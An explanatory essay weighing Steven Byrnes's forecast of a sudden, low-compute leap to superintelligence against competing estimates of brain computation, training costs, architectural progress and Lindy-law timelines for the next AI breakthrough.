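The idea goes back to the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky expected human-level AI to need only a few deep insights into intelligence, so a small team might build a system that went from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks. One of his main examples was human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout, yet only humans have been to the moon.

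Hanson thought intelligence came mostly from content, meaning a huge stock of facts, skills and special-purpose methods. He admired Cyc because Lenat had reached a similar view. Building that much content takes many people a long time, and companies can sell parts of it to one another. Hanson therefore expected gradual progress across the whole economy rather than a sudden leap by one team.

Yudkowsky also expected human-level AI to need very little hardware. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he said a superintelligence could probably write a human-level AI for a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He thought people might write one for a home computer from 1995 after a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes doubts the first claim because a 286 can use only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little to hold what a person knows.

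### Byrnes's four premises

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) forecasts that a small group with little computing power will make a sudden leap to superintelligence. He doesn't think the leap requires a system that rewrites itself, like Yudkowsky's seed AI.

Byrnes starts with the brain as proof that a general learning algorithm exists. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he believes that it runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out nearly blank. With that single design, people have learned to farm, do physics and run companies, which have little to do with life on the African savannah. Someone can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice, without needing a newly designed brain.

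From this Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which researchers haven't found and which language models lack. He thinks language models make up for it with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. The brain is strong evidence that some algorithm can produce human-level intelligence, but weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple. Byrnes points out that the brain's design has to fit in the genome. But the genome has about three billion letters, which at two bits each is 750 megabytes, or the text of several hundred long books. Only part of it describes the brain, but one commenter on Byrnes's article noted that this still leaves plenty of room for 20 separate innovations.

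His third premise is a guess that about one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI that thinks at human speed, using a thousandth of the computation that went into the largest language models of 2022.

The last premise is that the new approach will need little further research once it does something impressive that language models can't. Byrnes expects only 0 to 30 more person-years of work from that point to superintelligence. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. Language models learn by imitating people, which quickly brings them to a human level but helps less beyond it. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to learn more like AlphaZero, which improved through self-play and then passed the best human players with little extra effort from its designers.

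This premise is hard to test because Byrnes starts counting only once the new design outperforms language models at something important. Decades of work before that point wouldn't count, and the point becomes harder to reach every time language models improve.

If all four premises are right, tens of thousands of people and groups could train a superintelligence, and governments couldn't prevent it by watching large data centers. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new approach was probably 5 to 25 years away.

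### Twenty years of experience in two weeks

A person takes about 20 years to grow up, and Byrnes expects his AI to do the equivalent in "maybe a couple weeks". Twenty years is about 1,040 weeks, so this requires a speed-up of

1,040 / 2 = 520.

Byrnes mentions a more than 100-fold speed-up from running faster, learning from many experiences at once and avoiding human inefficiencies. A 100-fold speed-up would give a training time of about ten weeks.

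The hardware has to provide the rest. Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ operations per second is more than enough to run a human-level mind at human speed. Twenty years is 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so growing up would take

10¹⁴ × 6.3 × 10⁸ = 6.3 × 10²² operations.

His example of a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second. At that speed, training would take 24 years, slightly longer than a child needs.

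To finish in two weeks on that card, the mind could use only 1.6 × 10¹¹ operations per second, about 600 times less than Byrnes's upper limit. He thinks the limit might be 100 times too high, though he says he offers no justification for this. If so, one card would still take about three months. Byrnes accepts that a single card might need many months, and expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's data center chips. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, ten would take around ten weeks at his upper limit, and 52 would take two weeks. Real training rarely keeps chips fully busy, so these times are optimistic.

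The forecast is therefore better read as being about training on a small, cheap cluster than on one gaming card. The consequences would be nearly the same, since many universities and startups could afford ten H100s.

More chips also don't automatically make an AI learn faster. Suppose 520 copies of a beginner each take piano lessons for two weeks. They have had 20 years of lessons in total, but none of them can play a difficult sonata, because later lessons build on earlier ones. The copies would have to keep combining what they learned. Running one copy 520 times faster avoids this problem, but physical events still happen at their usual speed, so most of the AI's experience would have to come from text, video or simulations.

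### How much the brain computes

Byrnes bases his figure of 10¹⁴ on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith estimated that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times per second. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, imitating the brain would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Byrnes chooses lower values within these ranges.

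He also argues that copying an algorithm takes much less computing power than simulating the cells that run it. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but takes far longer if it has to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Likewise, a perfectly faithful imitation of the Super Nintendo game console needed a computer running at about 1,000 times the console's speed, while rougher imitations ran well on ordinary 1990s computers. This is a good reason to expect AI to need less computing power than a brain simulation, but only once somebody understands the brain's algorithm, which nobody does yet.

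Other estimates are much higher. Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimates that the brain does the equivalent of perhaps 10¹⁶ operations per second on a graphics chip. The median forecast on Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ for running a human-level AI five years after its first demonstration.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Operations to reach adulthood | Time on one RTX 4090 |
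|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 to 24,000 years |
| Byrnes (upper limit) | 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²² | 24 years |
| Cannell | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | 380 to 38,000 years |
| Metaculus, early 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10²⁶ | About 70,000 years |

The training totals for Carlsmith, Byrnes and Metaculus are their listed rates multiplied by 20 years. Cannell gave his own total, which assumes 32 years.

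By comparison, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, and Forethought puts today's runs at around 10²⁶. Language models have therefore used more computation than a human childhood by Byrnes's estimate, and about as much by the higher estimates. If Byrnes is right, a shortage of computation can't explain the abilities they still lack.

Much of the disagreement is about how well graphics chips would run such an AI. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* points out that the brain's signals are sparse, meaning only a few connections are active at any moment. An RTX 4090 reaches 10¹⁴ operations per second only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers, so it would waste much of that speed on sparse calculations.

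Memory may be an even tighter limit. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which an RTX 4090 can read from its memory 100 times per second. Cannell puts the brain's capacity at about 10 terabytes, which the card would need ten seconds to read once, even if it all fitted on the card. Byrnes replies that people probably use only a small part of their memory for any one thought.

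He has since raised his own limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so his estimate no longer guarantees that a human-level mind would fit. He still stands by his overall conclusion.

### Why nobody has found it yet

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is known for arguing that if a much better method existed, somebody would probably have found it by now. AI companies spend billions of dollars looking for improvements, and profitable technologies rarely appear many years after they become possible.

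Byrnes agrees that this is rare, but gives exceptions such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. A solution could be simple in hindsight and still take a long time to find.

The Riemann hypothesis has become a less helpful example for Byrnes. It still shows that an important problem can stay open for well over a century, but Alpöge proved it with the help of a language model, the technology Byrnes considers a dead end. The proof also doesn't seem simple in hindsight, since human mathematicians couldn't understand it, according to Landymore's headline.

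Suitcase wheels are also a poor comparison because anyone who thought of them could have tested them in an afternoon, whereas researchers have been trying to work out the cortex's algorithm for decades. Byrnes says that dozens of theories contradict one another. This supports his claim that the answer could still be undiscovered, but makes it less likely that a small team will find all of it at once.

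### Whether a weak version would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes that a new kind of AI would probably work badly before it worked well. Developers would try early versions on large clusters and combine them with language models. He expects someone with a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence. That would give other people time to notice and respond.

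Another commenter supported this with an argument from evolution. Natural selection keeps a change only if it is useful by itself or at least harmless, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that each helped a little. Researchers who found some of those parts should get a partly capable AI. A third commenter objected that this may not hold for people copying a finished design. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

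Byrnes accepts that weak versions will exist, but he expects them to be worse than language models, so hardly anyone will use or notice them. He also thinks combining the two would do more harm than good, because a system trained to imitate would learn to repeat a colleague's puzzling remark, whereas a person would ask what it means.

AlphaZero's predecessors offer some evidence for both sides. Greenblatt notes that between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to above the level of the best. But Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range, and some played quite well along the way using human games and rules of thumb. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation when developers choose a suitable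 network for each amount of computation.

How much work would remain after the first success also depends on where progress in AI usually comes from. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that researchers quickly get close to the best that a given approach can do. Drawing partly on Gundlach and colleagues, he estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and its proper settings, have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. If brain-like AI followed the same pattern, the main discovery would not be followed by a long series of improvements.

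He checks this against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of tests. Training it costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600.

These are rough guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. Even if they are right, they start from a transformer that already worked well, so they don't show how long it took to get that far. Byrnes mentions in his hardware article that researchers were using attention, the transformer's central mechanism, before 2017, alongside other parts that turned out to be unnecessary. So the most successful recent design had earlier, weaker versions that people published and used. This history fits Greenblatt's expectation better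 than it fits a jump from nothing to superintelligence.

### What evolution and culture already provide

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that most comparisons of how much data people and AI need to learn are unfair. People seem to need far less, which suggests that the brain has a much better algorithm, but a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent more than 15 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Evolution has also shaped the brain to learn these things easily.

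The article describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues that shows how much this background matters. They disguised the ladders, monsters and other objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognize them. People then took more than 20 minutes to finish the game, up from under two, and explored it almost at random.

Known methods can also learn from much less data than the earlier systems did. EfficientZero V2, a descendant of MuZero, scored above the human tester on the median Atari game after about two hours of play per game, although it did badly on some games with rare rewards. It needs less experience because it does more computation on what it has, by replaying old games and planning within its learned model. The brain's size, around 150 trillion synapses, could help in a similar way, because larger networks generally need less data to reach the same performance. The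 article concludes that human-level AI would need at least 1,000 times as much computing power as the best consumer card offers.

Byrnes replied in the comments that the comparison still favors the brain. If the teenager's advantage were only experience, engineers could train an existing algorithm on the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He says no known algorithm can do this. He also points out that more than 99% of the data from people's senses is probably visual, yet people born blind are just as capable at anything that doesn't require sight. A huge volume of sensory data therefore can't be the main reason people learn well.

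He bases his hardware forecast mainly on how much the brain computes, and a system that needs less data doesn't necessarily need less computation.

The genome is too small for evolution to have stored much knowledge about the world in it, but it can hold a good learning algorithm and a set of drives, such as curiosity. A developer who had that algorithm wouldn't need to repeat evolution in every training run. But somebody would have to find it first, and Byrnes's figures don't include that search, which could take far more computation and research than the final run.

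Inventing rockets took millions of people with the same brain design, who passed on what they learned over thousands of years. One brain without that inheritance wouldn't get far in a lifetime, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. An AI could read what people have already written, so it wouldn't have to start again. But to go far beyond human knowledge, it might need many copies and many experiments. Byrnes expects it to have many copies, and running them requires much more hardware than training one.

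### Whether the brain leaves room for improvement

Cannell thinks a sudden, enormous gain in efficiency is unlikely because the brain is already close to the practical limit. Yudkowsky had argued that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the laws of physics require. Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second on 10 watts. Making it a million times more efficient would leave around one electronvolt per operation, too little for ordinary computer circuits to work reliably.

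This objection is strong against Yudkowsky's claim but weaker against Byrnes's forecast. An RTX 4090 uses about 450 watts, so Byrnes's AI could use far more energy than a brain and still fit his description. Its algorithm would only need to match the brain's.

Cannell's argument about software matters more here. Over hundreds of millions of years, many kinds of brains evolved similar solutions. Cannell thinks AI researchers have now rediscovered these solutions as neural networks, so there is probably no radically better method left to find. He compares this with old game consoles, whose programmers soon learned to use nearly all of the hardware's capacity.

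One commenter on Byrnes's forecast pointed out that several newer architectures, including xLSTM, perform about as well as the transformer, which suggests that most of the remaining gains come from size. These architectures may also share a weakness, since their developers train them all in much the same way. Byrnes thinks the cortex works quite differently, because it keeps learning throughout life and its circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers. Nobody understands the cortex well enough to settle this. But by Cannell's estimate of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, even if the brain is the right model for AI, imitating it could take far more computation than a gaming card can provide.

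### What language models have done since 2025

The simplest objection to this forecast is that large language models will reach human-level AI first. Byrnes replied in 2025 that they never would, whatever developers added to them. He gave no argument for this and expected events to settle it "quite soon".

Some of what he wrote is now out of date. He expected language models to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools, and not become good enough to do research autonomously. Anthropic's agents have since found better training methods than those experienced researchers proposed, though people still chose the problems and how to score the results. He also described existing human knowledge as a natural limit for systems that learn by imitation, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis went beyond it.

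His robot example is also dated. He used it to show what a general algorithm could do without special robotics software. Claude Opus 5.5 showed some of that flexibility in the Apple study, but was too slow to match a person with a few hours' practice.

No AI has yet been shown to pass his test of building a billion-dollar company without human help, and the games that GPT-6 Astra mastered are much simpler than running a business.

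Byrnes explained his later view in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). He accepts that reinforcement learning makes a big practical difference, but thinks imitation contributes far more. In a made-up example, a network with random parameters has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of completing a task. Imitation raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, then

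log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits from imitation

log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10 bits from reinforcement learning.

By this count, imitation supplied 97% of the bits. But the last ten bits are disproportionately important, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is of little use for most jobs.

In the comments, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians could quickly understand recent results from language models using concepts they already had. He contrasted this with AlphaZero, which had rebuilt and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the games it played. A few months later, mathematicians had difficulty with the Riemann proof, which counts against his claim about language models but doesn't show that the model had built a new field of mathematics by itself.

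He still believes that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models never will. He admits he finds it hard to turn this belief into specific predictions about what future models will be unable to do. Until he does, new achievements by language models can make his view less plausible but can't clearly refute it.

### How soon a new approach might arrive

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that human-level AI could be close even if language models are a dead end. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last a good while longer. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years, with a 25% chance of it within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same rule gives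 a wait of 16 years, with a 25% chance of it within about five.

These figures follow from one assumption. Let T be the whole gap between two advances and a the number of years since the last one. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, then a/T is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The remaining wait is longer than t years when T is greater than a + t, which is the same as a/T being less than a/(a + t). So

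P(wait longer than t) = a / (a + t).

The chance that the advance has already come is 50% when t = a. It is 25% when the formula equals 0.75, which happens at t = a/3. That is three years if a = 9 and about 5.3 years if a = 16.

The result depends almost entirely on the choice of a. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes several other possible starting points.

| Last comparable advance | a | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
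|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Multilayer networks, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

The choice of row depends on how big the missing idea is, and people disagree about that. If human-level AI needs only something like chain-of-thought reasoning, it may arrive next year. If it needs something as basic as multilayer networks, the same formula gives an even chance that it will not arrive before 2085. The missing piece might also take two or three advances instead of one.

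People also recognize most breakthroughs only in hindsight. Few could have known in 2017 how important the transformer would become, and a design from the last few years may already be the next breakthrough. In that case, *a* measures the time since the wrong event.

A commenter on Byrnes's article was more cautious, giving about a 20% chance of human-level AI within ten years if current progress stalls. In Alexander's formula, that chance means a = 40, which would put the last comparable advance in the mid-1980s, around the time researchers adopted backpropagation, the method still used to train neural networks. The commenter instead reasoned from the falling price of computation. A training run of 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a human lifetime of computation by that estimate, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030, so many more groups will be able to experiment at that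 scale.

Alexander expects the pace to be faster than his formula implies, because the number of AI researchers is growing and AI will help them. He also thinks a new design would spread quickly, since companies already own the computers to scale it up. They would turn to a new design when language models stopped improving, and progress would continue. His argument supports Byrnes on how soon a new approach might come, but it implies that the approach would run in the largest data centers instead of on a gaming card.
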